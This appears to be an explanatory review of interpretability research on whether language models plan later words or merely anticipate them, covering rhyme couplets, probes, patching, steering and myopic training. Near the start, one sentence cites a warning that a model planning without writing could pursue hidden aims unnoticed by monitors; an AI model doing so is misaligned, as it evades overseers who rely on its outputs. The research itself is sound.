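# How to tell a plan from anticipation in a language model: whether a changed goal word changes the words before it

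## How a language model can hold information about words it has not written

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Researchers who study these networks' internals have found that the numbers a model computes as it writes often contain information about words it will only write later, such as the rhyme at the end of a line of verse, the noun that answers a question, or a digit further on in a line of code. They disagree about whether this information amounts to a plan. A plan here means a representation of a later word that causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words before it so that they lead to it. Anticipation means only that information about the later word is present, whether or not it guides what the model writes before that word.

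The difference has some practical importance. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) warn in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model able to plan without writing anything down could pursue hidden aims unnoticed by whoever monitors its output.

### One token at a time

Models work in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. Given the tokens so far, the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these single steps:

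P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Writing a text's probability as a product of next-token probabilities does not imply that the model computes nothing about later tokens. This formula is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any distribution over texts, including the verses of a poet who always chooses the rhyme first. The model has to output one token at a time, but what it computes before each token depends on how the network works inside.

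The models discussed here are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token position starts with a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for its token, and each layer adds something to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into probabilities for the next token. The intermediate values in this process are called activations.

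A layer has two parts. The multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. An attention head at one position assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them to its own position's residual stream. Because attention never draws on later positions, the activations at an early position stay the same however much text follows. Every later position can use them, but a head in layer 20 has access only to what the first 19 layers produced at the earlier positions. Anything computed near the top of the stack at one position can therefore affect only higher layers at the next.

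An early position can influence a much later word through the text, since each token the model writes becomes part of its input, and through attention, which is not visible in the text. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) take it as known that transformers prepare information at one position and use it at later ones, and ask why this happens. Elhage and colleagues also believe that the residual stream often has room set aside for information about tokens other than the current one.

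### The carrot couplet

The most discussed example comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Here "rabbit" is the target word, the later word the model may be planning to write. The tokens from "His" to "starving" are the intermediate tokens. The place to look for a plan is the line break, because the model processes that token just before writing the second line and has already seen everything it needs to pick a rhyme.

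Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, distinguish two ways a model could finish the couplet. In improvisation, the model selects each word to suit the words so far, and only at the end of the line does it select one that rhymes with "grab it" and fits the sense. Attention makes this easy because it gives the model access to the end of the first line. In planning, the model selects "rabbit" in advance and writes each word so that the line can end with it. Improvisation was the natural guess, and according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan, but concluded that it did.

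The finished couplet doesn't show whether the model planned "rabbit" in advance, because the words already written can also explain each step toward it. The phrase "like a starving" may have been preparation for "rabbit", but a man grabbing a carrot already makes hunger a likely subject, and hunger makes "starving" likely. After "like a starving", in a poem with a carrot in it, a rabbit is a fairly obvious animal even without the rhyme.

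A good rhyme does not show that a model planned it. Nainani and colleagues gave the same opening line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model from Google, and it answered with a line that rhymed well, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". When they traced the computation behind it, they found no sign of planning, because the components that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the final word. Their tools could have missed a plan, but the line would read the same either way. For this reason, Ma and Rui argue in *Where's the Plan?* (2026) that tests of a model's behaviour may underestimate how much it plans, and that researchers have to examine the activations.

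### Tools for examining activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. Ma and Rui had models complete 1,000 couplets, recorded the activations at the line break, and trained a linear classifier to predict the rhyme word that the model went on to write. They then tested it on 200 further couplets. If a probe does well on text it was not trained on, the activations contain the information in some form, but this does not show that the model uses it.

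Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and observes the output. The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of "the capital of Italy is" and "the capital of France is". If copying an activation from the Italian prompt into the French one changes the output from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two countries. The method cannot detect information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. For verse, a researcher can copy the activation at the line break from one couplet into the run on another couplet with a different rhyme.

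Steering is a gentler intervention. The researcher adds a vector to the activations, or subtracts one, while the model writes. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, use a simple recipe. They average the activations at one position over 85 first lines that end in one rhyme, do the same for another rhyme, and take the difference:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

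They add the result at a single token, either the line break or the last word before it. They chose the factor of 1.5 because a slightly enlarged vector worked more consistently. In one example, the first line ends in "wing" and Gemma-2-9B follows with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words ending in *-ight*, the model instead writes "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

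Both patching and this kind of steering work on whole vectors, without showing what the parts of a vector represent. To find that out, researchers look for features. A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to stand for one concept, such as rabbits, or words that rhyme with "stayed". Researchers would prefer to study single neurons, but a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it has to spread each concept over many of them.

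To find features, researchers train a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes in the model's activations and tries to reproduce them by way of a very wide middle layer, and the training pushes nearly all the units in that layer to zero on any given input. The few that remain active often correspond to something a person can recognise. A transcoder has the same shape and a different job. It takes in what goes into one of the model's MLPs and predicts what comes out, so its features stand in for a step of the computation. Hanna and Ameisen write it as

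z = f(W_enc h + b_enc),  predicted output = W_dec z + b_dec

where h is the input to the MLP, f is a fixed non-linear function, and z is the list of feature activations, mostly zeros. To label a feature, they examine the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens that it makes more likely. They can then set it to zero, or multiply it, and observe what the model writes.

These tools give an incomplete picture. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with transcoder features, and the substitute predicted the same next token as the original on only half of their test prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The term "feature" also has no settled definition. Failing to find a "rabbit" feature in a model is therefore weak evidence that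 the model has no representation of the word. Interventions that visibly change the original model's output are more reliable, since they do not depend on the substitute being accurate.

### Readable, causal and shaping

Suppose a researcher finds that the activations at the line break after "grab it" carry information about "rabbit". That finding could support three different claims, which people easily confuse.

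The most modest claim is that a probe can read the later word from the activations. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though the task requires no planning. Probes will give similar results on any text with some regularity. In the carrot couplet, a probe might do well just because the first line mentions a carrot and ends in a particular sound.

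A stronger claim is that the representation causes the later word, so that changing the representation changes the word. Researchers call this forward planning. A representation can be readable without causing the later word. Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, two large open models, but patching the activations there had almost no effect on the rhyme. Both models still took the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

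A representation that causes a later word may have no effect on the words before it. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model completing "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". The model may well represent Austin by the time it has processed "Texas", and deleting that representation may prevent it from writing "Austin". But it would still have written "is" first without that representation.

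The most important claim for planning is therefore that the representation shapes the intermediate tokens so that they lead to the target word, which researchers call backward planning. Suppose "rabbit" is replaced with "habit" in the activations at the line break of the carrot couplet. If the stored word controls only the ending, the line should become something like "His hunger was like a starving habit", which rhymes but makes little sense. If the stored word also shapes the words before it, the line should change well before its last word. Lindsey and colleagues got such a line from Claude 3.5 Haiku, "His hunger was a powerful habit", but one well-chosen line cannot show how common this is.

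The evidence comes from three kinds of experiment. Some change how models learn, to test whether training rewards them for preparing for later tokens. Others decode activations with probes and similar tools, which shows little more than whether a later word can be read from them. The third kind uses steering and patching to intervene while a model writes. This is the most direct way to test whether a represented word causes the ending and whether the words before the ending change to match.

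## Training experiments: pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Developers train language models to predict the next token, so it is not obvious why a model should compute anything about later ones. Wu and colleagues propose two explanations. Under pre-caching, training rewards the model for computing something at one position that is useless there but helps at later positions. Under breadcrumbs, what the model computes to predict the next token also happens to help with later ones. For example, a model that has just read a line about a carrot has to represent the topic to choose its next word, and the same information will still help six words later.

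Either way, a probe could find information about later words in the activations. To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues changed what training could reinforce.

### The two parts of the training signal

At each position j, the model assigns some probability to the actual next token, and the loss ℓⱼ is the negative logarithm of that probability. Training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to reduce the sum of these losses. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the total loss changes with each weight.

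The model uses the same weights at every position, which makes it hard to see where the signal comes from. Wu and colleagues therefore imagine that each position has its own copy of the weights, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Attention never draws on later positions, so ℓⱼ depends only on the copies up to j. By the chain rule, the gradient is then

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

with all the copies set equal to θ at the end. For a text with three positions, the terms are:

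- position 1: ∂ℓ₁/∂θ₁ + ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₁ + ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₁
- position 2: ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₂ + ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₂
- position 3: ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₃

The first term in each row is the diagonal one, which covers how a position's computation affects its own prediction. The other terms are off-diagonal and cover its effect on later predictions. In the carrot couplet, the diagonal term at the line break concerns only the word "His". An off-diagonal term links the line break to the position of "starving", where the model has to predict "rabbit". If storing a rhyme at the line break makes "rabbit" more likely there, this term strengthens the model's tendency to store it.

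Myopic training deletes the off-diagonal terms. Attention works as usual while the model reads, so later positions can use the activations computed at earlier ones. But when the software computes the weight updates, it treats those earlier activations as fixed numbers. An error in predicting "rabbit" can still train the model to make better use of the activations at the line break, but it can't train the model to store something there to help predict "rabbit".

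Wu and colleagues define the myopia gap as the myopic model's loss minus the ordinary model's loss. If breadcrumbs are enough, the gap should be small. They also prove that myopic training converges to weights that make each position's own prediction as good as possible, given a fixed past. The proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which real networks do not have.

### From sines to web text

Wu and colleagues started with a task that a small model can hardly do without pre-caching. The input is a series of random numbers xₙ, each with a random switch zₙ that is on with probability p. The model has to output

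yₙ = xₙ if the switch is off
yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if it is on

The value sin(10xₙ) is useless at position n but may be useful at any of the next ten positions. A two-layer transformer can compute one sine per position in its first layer and add up ten stored sines in its second. Without the stored sines, the second layer has to compute all ten at once, which is far harder for a network of that size.

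The ordinary models learned to store the sines. With p = 0.3, their loss, scaled by p, was 0.0030, compared with 1.03 for the myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. With p = 0.01, about 90% of the sines are never used at a later position, yet the ordinary model's scaled loss was still only 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model. Probes also found sin(10xₙ) in the first layer's output at position n. Because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear relationship, the probes could not have computed the sine from xₙ themselves.

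Integer multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 small architecture on 10 million products of numbers with up to eight digits. Both the ordinary and the myopic model were perfect on short numbers but failed on the longest. On numbers of intermediate length, the ordinary model did better. It got 99% of products right when multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, compared with 26% for the myopic model. For seven digits times four, the figures were 96% and 60%.

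Padding the numbers with extra zeros widened the gap between the ordinary and myopic models. When numbers had at most five digits, padding them to ten places instead of five improved the ordinary model, which apparently used the extra positions for calculation. The myopic model's accuracy on the hardest products fell from 39% to 5%. Its training did not reward useful computation at the zeros, and the longer input probably made the relevant digits harder to find.

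The results were different for natural language, where Wu and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million passages of web text, each cut to 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a third model with no access to earlier positions 5.33. The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context, even though its training did not reward preparing information for later positions. It was slightly better than the ordinary model at the start of a text and fell behind as the text went on, as one would expect if the ordinary model gives up a little accuracy early in exchange for better predictions later.

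They also measured how much preparing for later tokens worsens the ordinary model's next-token predictions. They trained another network to predict the next token using past activations from the frozen ordinary model, so nothing the new network computed could help with later predictions. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. At this size, then, preparing for later tokens hardly worsened the ordinary model's next-token predictions, and most of the information it passed forward was breadcrumbs.

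In the last experiment, Wu and colleagues took Pythia models, a family of open models with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and trained each one further on 10 million sequences, once in the ordinary way and once myopically. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap between the two versions widened with size. They conclude that pre-caching matters more in larger models. This result is harder to interpret than the others because every model started from an ordinarily trained checkpoint. The myopic versions began with whatever pre-caching was already there, and the change of training method may have hurt larger models more.

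These models are small and old. The largest has less than a tenth of the parameters of Qwen3-32B, where researchers have since looked for rhyme planning. The gap is also an average over all tokens. Rhyme words are rare in web text, so a model could pre-cache all of them and the average loss would barely change.

### Later tests of the same question

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained four-layer models on simple children's stories. They found a much larger gap, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for ordinary ones. Their stricter method may partly explain why the gap was larger. Wu and colleagues let later positions train the weights that attention uses to read earlier activations, while Rofin and colleagues describe cutting the signal after those weights. Rofin and colleagues' models were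 also far smaller and were trained only briefly.

Probes identified parts of speech and grammatical roles about as well in myopic models as in ordinary ones. Pre-caching clearly mattered for only one feature, how far into the story a token was, which depends on the broader course of the narrative.

Rofin and colleagues identify a third source of features, circuit sharing. The model applies the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns because it helps at some positions also runs at positions where it doesn't help. They measured this in a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They trained the model once, then repeated the run with the same random seed and data, calculating at each step how far each part of the gradient moved a feature towards its final form. The model represents some squares even though they make no difference to which moves are legal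 next. For these squares, the gradient from the immediate prediction had no detectable influence, pre-caching had a small positive influence, and circuit sharing seems to have had a larger one. So a feature that does not help with the next token is not necessarily the result of pre-caching, and myopic training would not necessarily remove it.

For a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, they could not repeat the training and used an approximation. They deleted one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on the tokens after it:

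Q = (total change in later predictions) / (change in the next prediction)

A high Q suggests pre-caching, at least for models close to the finished one. Rofin and colleagues then trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five positions ahead, and found that high-Q features contributed less to these predictions than low-Q features. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and conclude that look-ahead in language models does not come from implicit planning. Breadcrumbs are a reasonable explanation for ordinary text, but the conclusion about planning holds only if a plan has to be pre-cached.

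### Why a feature exists and what it does

Pre-caching and breadcrumbs are explanations of why a model learned a feature. Whether the feature is a plan depends on what it does in the finished model, that is, whether it causes the target word and shapes the intermediate tokens. Hanna and Ameisen define planning in this second way, and they point out that Wu and colleagues' focus on representations that do not help with the next token is a different one. The two distinctions cut across each other:

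| | Not a plan | A plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Breadcrumb** (helps with the next token) | In 0, 2, 4, 6, the current number and the step of two | "accountant", when it makes the model write "an" |
| **Pre-cached** (does not help with the next token) | "Austin", stored at "Texas" and used only after "is" | A rhyme stored at the line break that affects only later words of the line |

In the "accountant" example, Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3-14B a prompt ending "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word has to be "a" or "an", and the right choice depends on the noun after it. Features for "accountant" are active at "is" and push the model towards "an". Even myopic training would reward this representation, because it helps predict the next word. It is also a plan, because a later word determines an earlier one.

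To produce the next number in the sequence, the model needs the current number and the step, which are also enough to work out all later numbers. The later numbers do not affect how the model computes the earlier ones.

The "Austin" example is the reverse of the "accountant" example. If training led the model to look up the capital as soon as it reads "Texas", because this makes the answer easier to produce two tokens later, that would be pre-caching in the full sense. It would not be a plan, because the model would write "is" anyway. The sines in Wu and colleagues' first experiment are similar. They are intermediate results stored for later use, and computing more of them would not make them a plan.

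The carrot couplet may be an example of the remaining combination. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "rabbit" with "habit", the first three words, "His hunger was", stayed the same. If the stored rhyme has no influence on "His", it does not help at the line break, and the model must have learned to put it there through later losses or circuit sharing. The stored rhyme still changes the line from the fourth word on. One example can't establish this, since the probability of "His" may have changed even though the word did not.

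The size of the myopia gap is therefore poor evidence for or against planning. A model with no gap could still plan by working out the likely rhyme afresh at every word and using it to choose the next word. Poets often choose their rhymes early, so a good guess at the rhyme helps to predict the words before it, and the diagonal terms alone reward that. A large gap can also arise where there is nothing to plan. Arithmetic fixes the digits of a product, so a model that pre-caches partial results cannot choose which digits lead up to the last one.

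### Learning from text that is already correct

A separate argument concerns how much ordinary training encourages planning. In ordinary training, called teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of an existing text from the true earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) accept that a perfect next-token predictor could reproduce any text, including carefully planned text. But they argue that teacher forcing can fail to produce such a predictor, because the true earlier tokens reveal too much about the ones that follow.

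They built a small puzzle to show this. Several paths of equal length lead from a start point. The model receives the start, a goal at the end of one path and a shuffled list of all the links, and has to write out the path from start to goal. The only real decision is the first step. A model can find that step easily by working backwards from the goal, since only one link leads into each point.

Models that had reached perfect accuracy on their training examples did no better than chance on new puzzles of the same kind. With five paths, they were right about one time in five. This held for transformers, including a pretrained GPT-2 large, and for Mamba, a different architecture. Under teacher forcing, the model sees the previous point of the correct path, so at every step after the first it only has to look up the link that leaves that point. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the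 Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its trainer. When they gave their models a wrong first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end.

Once the model has learned the shortcut, it learns nothing about finding the goal from the later steps. Only the first step still requires the backward search, and its loss improves only if the whole search is right. If a search has five stages with ten possible operations each, only one of the 100,000 combinations lowers the loss, and a nearly correct one helps no more than any other wrong one. Two changes to the training support this diagnosis. Models learned the puzzle when they had to write the path in reverse, which removes the difficult first step. Some also learned it on easier graphs when Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the correct path from the input and made the model predict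 the whole path at once, although in most cases this was too hard.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same problem arises with stories. A model that learns from finished novels can predict the resolution from the backstory already on the page, so it may never learn that the author had to invent the backstory before writing the opening conflict. They did not test this. The same reasoning applies to couplets. When the model has to predict "rabbit" in training, it has already seen "like a starving", which makes "rabbit" much easier to predict.

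Researchers disagree about how general this result is. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, confirmed that standard training fails on the puzzle even with nine points, but found that small changes make it learnable. One was to hide or scramble some of the correct path during training, which forces the model to practise following several links at a time. Another was to train the model to rank all the remaining steps instead of predicting only the next. Frydenlund therefore calls the general claim "unfounded, or at least extremely limited", and attributes the failure to the puzzle's extreme simplicity, which leaves no easier sub-problems to learn from. The training changes worked less reliably as the graphs grew.

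*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) limits the claim in another way. Its models memorised one large graph instead of reading a new one in each prompt. They could then predict the first step towards goals whose paths they had never seen in full, even when their only path-finding training was on that first step. Accuracy was as high as 100%, and the graphs had up to 50,000 points. The models' internal representations placed the two ends of a path close together, which turned a long search into a simple comparison. The models still fail at the original version, where the graph is in the prompt. Rhyming is probably closer to the memorised case, since a model's weights already store which words sound alike and which are associated with carrots. The puzzle is therefore weak evidence that teacher forcing prevents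 models from planning rhymes.

Off-diagonal terms reward a position for storing information that helps predict later words, but they never reward choosing a word because it makes later words easier to predict, since the training text fixes the next word. A model can therefore learn to write "starving" to lead up to "rabbit" only by imitating people who wrote that way. The online essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls such training "consequence-blind" because the model's choices don't affect the data it learns from, unless the data include text that AI models wrote.

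One response is to keep the given text but train the model to predict further ahead. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) train a model to pause at selected positions and make several internal predictions before it chooses a word. They compare these predictions with the next several tokens of the true text. This method beat ordinary training on mazes, Sudoku and a reasoning task called ProsQA.

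Reinforcement learning shapes early words more directly, because the model writes a whole answer and training makes its choices more or less likely according to the answer's score. If the score depends on a rhyme and an early word leaves no good way to reach it, training makes that word less likely. This is a reason to expect later goals to shape intermediate tokens more in models trained on their own outputs. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) similarly attributes the short horizons of early language models to next-token prediction and the better planning of OpenAI's o1 models to reinforcement learning. But the o1 models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so much of the improvement may come from written plans. The improvement therefore does not show that reinforcement learning strengthens the influence of an unwritten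 target word.

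## Decoding experiments: reading later words from the activations

Decoding experiments test what information about later words a model's activations hold and how far ahead it reaches, while training experiments help explain why the model holds it. Successful decoding on its own shows only anticipation, although some researchers treat it as evidence of planning.

### From a few tokens to a whole answer

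*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how much a single vector reveals about the tokens beyond the next one in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model continues with "New York City". The model predicts "New" from the vector at "in", and the paper tested whether that vector also contained information about "York" and "City".

They first trained linear maps to predict later tokens directly from the vector. At a middle layer, these maps got the token after the next one right about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a baseline that used only the frequencies of token pairs. They then copied the vector into the model while it processed an unrelated prompt, and checked whether it produced the original continuation. Everyday phrases such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" worked badly as the new prompt. Training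 an artificial ten-token prompt for the purpose raised accuracy to just over 48%. For names that run over several tokens, accuracy was 44% for the second token ahead and 37% for the fourth, the furthest they tested.

These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and in the copying experiments they supplied the true tokens in between. When predicting "York", for example, the model had both the copied vector and the word "New", which suggests "York" on its own. The linear maps were not given the tokens in between, and they did only slightly better than the baseline.

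Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. They trained probes on the activations at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict a property of the whole answer. The properties were:

- the length of the answer
- the number of steps in a maths solution
- the animal that a story would introduce
- the option the model would choose after explaining its reasoning
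- whether its answer to a hard question would be right
- whether it would correctly accept or reject a statement

Probes on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and on their base versions, beat random guessing on every property. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rank correlation between predicted and actual length was 0.85 on new prompts from the same dataset and 0.64 on prompts from a different dataset. Within each model family, probes for length and animals did better on larger models.

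Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *ParaScopes*, tried to recover the next paragraph from the activations at the double line break before it. They mainly used Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. One method copies those activations into a run with no other context and has the model continue from there. The other trains a linear map from the activations to a vector that summarises the coming paragraph, and a separate model turns that vector into text. They scored the results for overall similarity to the real paragraph and had another language model judge whether the topic and details matched.

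| | Similarity | Related topic or closer | Shared details with some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copied activations** | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| **Linear map** | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| **Model with the full context** | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

A model with no information about the paragraph scored 0.20 for similarity, and one that received the paragraph's first five tokens scored 0.50. Pochinkov and colleagues therefore describe the activations as holding about five tokens' worth of information about future text. This figure measures the amount of information, not how far ahead it reaches. The opening words of a paragraph often reveal its topic, and the topic is most of what the linear map recovered. Outlines of whole answers were harder to decode. About half of the decoded outlines matched the real subject at least moderately, but only 24% shared even minimal details.

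Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when the information appears, using Gemma-2-9B. When they copied activations from tokens just before the break, the resulting text barely resembled the second paragraph, with a similarity of 0.12. When they copied activations from the break itself, the similarity rose to 0.48. They conclude that the model typically forms its plan for a paragraph only when it reaches the break. However, a token in the middle of a paragraph naturally leads to the rest of that paragraph, so this method could easily miss a topic that the model had stored for later.

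### Why readable information need not be a plan

Dong and colleagues conclude that a model plans if a probe can predict a property of its answer better than chance. Pochinkov and colleagues use a similar definition, which they call the Decodability Hypothesis, but warn that a complex probe might indicate plans that do not exist.

It is easy to see how this could happen. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the software always chose the most probable token. The prompt x therefore determined the whole answer, including any later word w:

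w = F(x)

The activations h at the end of the prompt also depend only on x. If h preserves enough information about the prompt, some function gives w from h, whether or not the model has worked out w by that point. A sufficiently powerful probe could therefore compute w from h itself, so the test is how simple a probe can be and still succeed. *Pareto Probing* (2020) describes the usual advice, which is to keep probes simple because a complex one may have learned the task instead of reading the answer from the activations.

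Simple probes reduce this problem but don't remove it. A probe on Hanna and Ameisen's model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 could predict the number ten places ahead just by adding 20 to the current one. They also mention a model that always writes the same token. A probe could predict its output perfectly from any activation, even though no activation is needed to predict it.

Dong and colleagues found that their probes stopped improving at 128 hidden units or fewer, and they take this as a sign that the information is easy to find. But a small network can also learn that requests for essays get long answers, or that stories set at a pond tend to feature ducks. A probe that relied on such associations could also beat random guessing, so a more informative comparison would be with a classifier given only the text of the prompt.

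Probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly show most clearly why it is difficult to tell a plan from anticipation. A model presumably does not plan to get a question wrong, so a probe that predicts errors is more likely to be detecting how hard the question is than a plan.

Dong and colleagues did guard against one shortcut. If a model has to answer yes or no in the language of the prompt, a probe could distinguish "oui" or "non" from "yes" or "no" just by detecting the language. They therefore had models explain their reasoning before choosing an option, so that the first token would not reveal the choice. This makes the probe less likely to rely on the next token, but the probe can still rely on the question.

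They also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers, and the estimates were far worse than the probes' predictions. They conclude that models encode more planning information than they can express. But the probes were trained on many prompts paired with actual answer lengths, so the probes may have learned the connection between prompts and lengths themselves.

Dong and colleagues also applied the probes while the models were writing. Accuracy was high at first, fell in the middle of the answer and rose again towards the end. They suggest that models start with an overall plan, then concentrate on local word choices, and return to the plan as the context makes it clearer. But they had trained the probes at the end of the prompt, so accuracy may have fallen in the middle only because the same information takes a different form at later positions.

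Another problem is that models carry information that their task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They then probed the models for tense, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. In one model, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same kind of model trained on an equal amount of unrestricted text.

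Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the models started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained on the full dataset but started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to around 61%. In artificial tasks, models encoded a property well above chance even when it was random noise for the task. These models were small and worked differently from today's language models, but the basic finding still seems to apply. Ma and Rui, for example, recently found unused rhyme information at the line break in large models.

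Copying activations into another prompt is an intervention, but it shows only that the model can use them when it has little other information. In the original run, the model also had the full text and may have relied on that instead.

### The animal-story experiment

Hanna and Ameisen took one of Dong and colleagues' tasks and added the missing causal test. They took the first sentences of 1,000 simple children's stories and prompted each model to add a sentence introducing a new animal character. For each model, they kept the prompts that led to its four most common animals, usually more than 600 prompts. They then trained small probes to predict the animal from the activations at the last token of the prompt.

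They scored the probes by F1. For each animal, precision is the share of the probe's guesses of that animal that were right, and recall is the share of that animal's stories that the probe identified. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Random guessing would score about 0.25, averaged over four animals. In Llama-3-8B, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer after the first, much as Dong and colleagues had found. Scores were close to 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and below 0.5 for the other Qwen3 models. The Llama scores were already high after a couple of layers, when the model had done little computation that could have selected an animal. This suggests that the probes may have relied on simple cues in the story.

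To test whether the models used this information, Hanna and Ameisen paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. Suppose that the first story leads to a fox and the second to a rabbit. The test then has three steps:

1. Run the model on the rabbit prompt and save the activations at the last token, at every layer.
2. Run the model on the fox prompt, but replace the activations at its last token with the saved ones.
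3. Let the model write its sentence and check which animal appears.

Because the patch covers every layer, the new sentence always begins with the same token as the rabbit sentence. When the model later uses the last position of the prompt, it also gets the values from the rabbit story. The earlier positions, including the opening sentence of the fox story, stay the same. If the model had already chosen an animal and stored it only at the last token, it should now write about a rabbit.

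In every model tested, the animal changed in fewer than 30% of cases, and it changed to the other story's animal in fewer than 10%. Llama-3-8B responded more strongly than the Qwen3 models.

Even the few matches may be coincidental. A different first word can change the rest of the sentence, and the animal may change as a side effect. If the new animals were spread evenly over the three other common ones, a third would match the second story by chance.

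The most likely explanation is that the opening sentence influences both the activations and the animal. If a story is set at a pond, the last token of the prompt probably carries some information about the pond, which a probe can use to predict a duck. When the model generates the animal, it can get information about the pond from the opening sentence through attention. Replacing the activations at the last token does little to prevent this.

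The words before the animal also give little sign of a plan. In one story, Mia and Dad are polishing their car, and the model continues, "As they worked, a small, curious fox darted into the garage". A cat, a squirrel or a puppy could be small and curious too. Even if the patch had reliably turned the fox into a squirrel, the words before it would not have needed to change, as with "Austin" in the earlier example.

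Hanna and Ameisen consider such generic wording typical of the task, although they did not measure how common it is. This wording also limits what the experiment can show about other kinds of text. An animal can enter a children's story after almost any words, so the model has little need to prepare for it. A line of verse that must end in a particular rhyme requires more preparation.

### What decoding is still good for

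A probe can be useful even if the information it reads is not causal. Dong and colleagues suggest using probes to predict how long an answer will be, so that a company can allocate computing power, or to catch likely errors before the model makes them. Both uses need only a correlation that holds on new prompts. The length correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.64 on a different dataset, which suggests that it may hold only in part.

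Decoding can also narrow the search for candidates for a causal test, since it takes less computing than intervening on every combination of layer and position. In GPT-J, later tokens were easiest to read in the middle layers, while the next token was easiest to read in the last. Pochinkov and colleagues mixed activations from two prompts that asked for different second topics, such as kidney disease and monster trucks, and found that the layers between about 60% and 80% of the way through the network had the most influence on the next paragraph.

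Decoding can also cover properties broader than a single word, such as the topic of a paragraph or the number of steps in a proof, which have no single target word that a researcher could replace. The ParaScopes methods output ordinary text, so the researcher does not have to decide in advance what to look for. This could help to find goals that nobody thought to write a probe for, although the methods currently recover few details.

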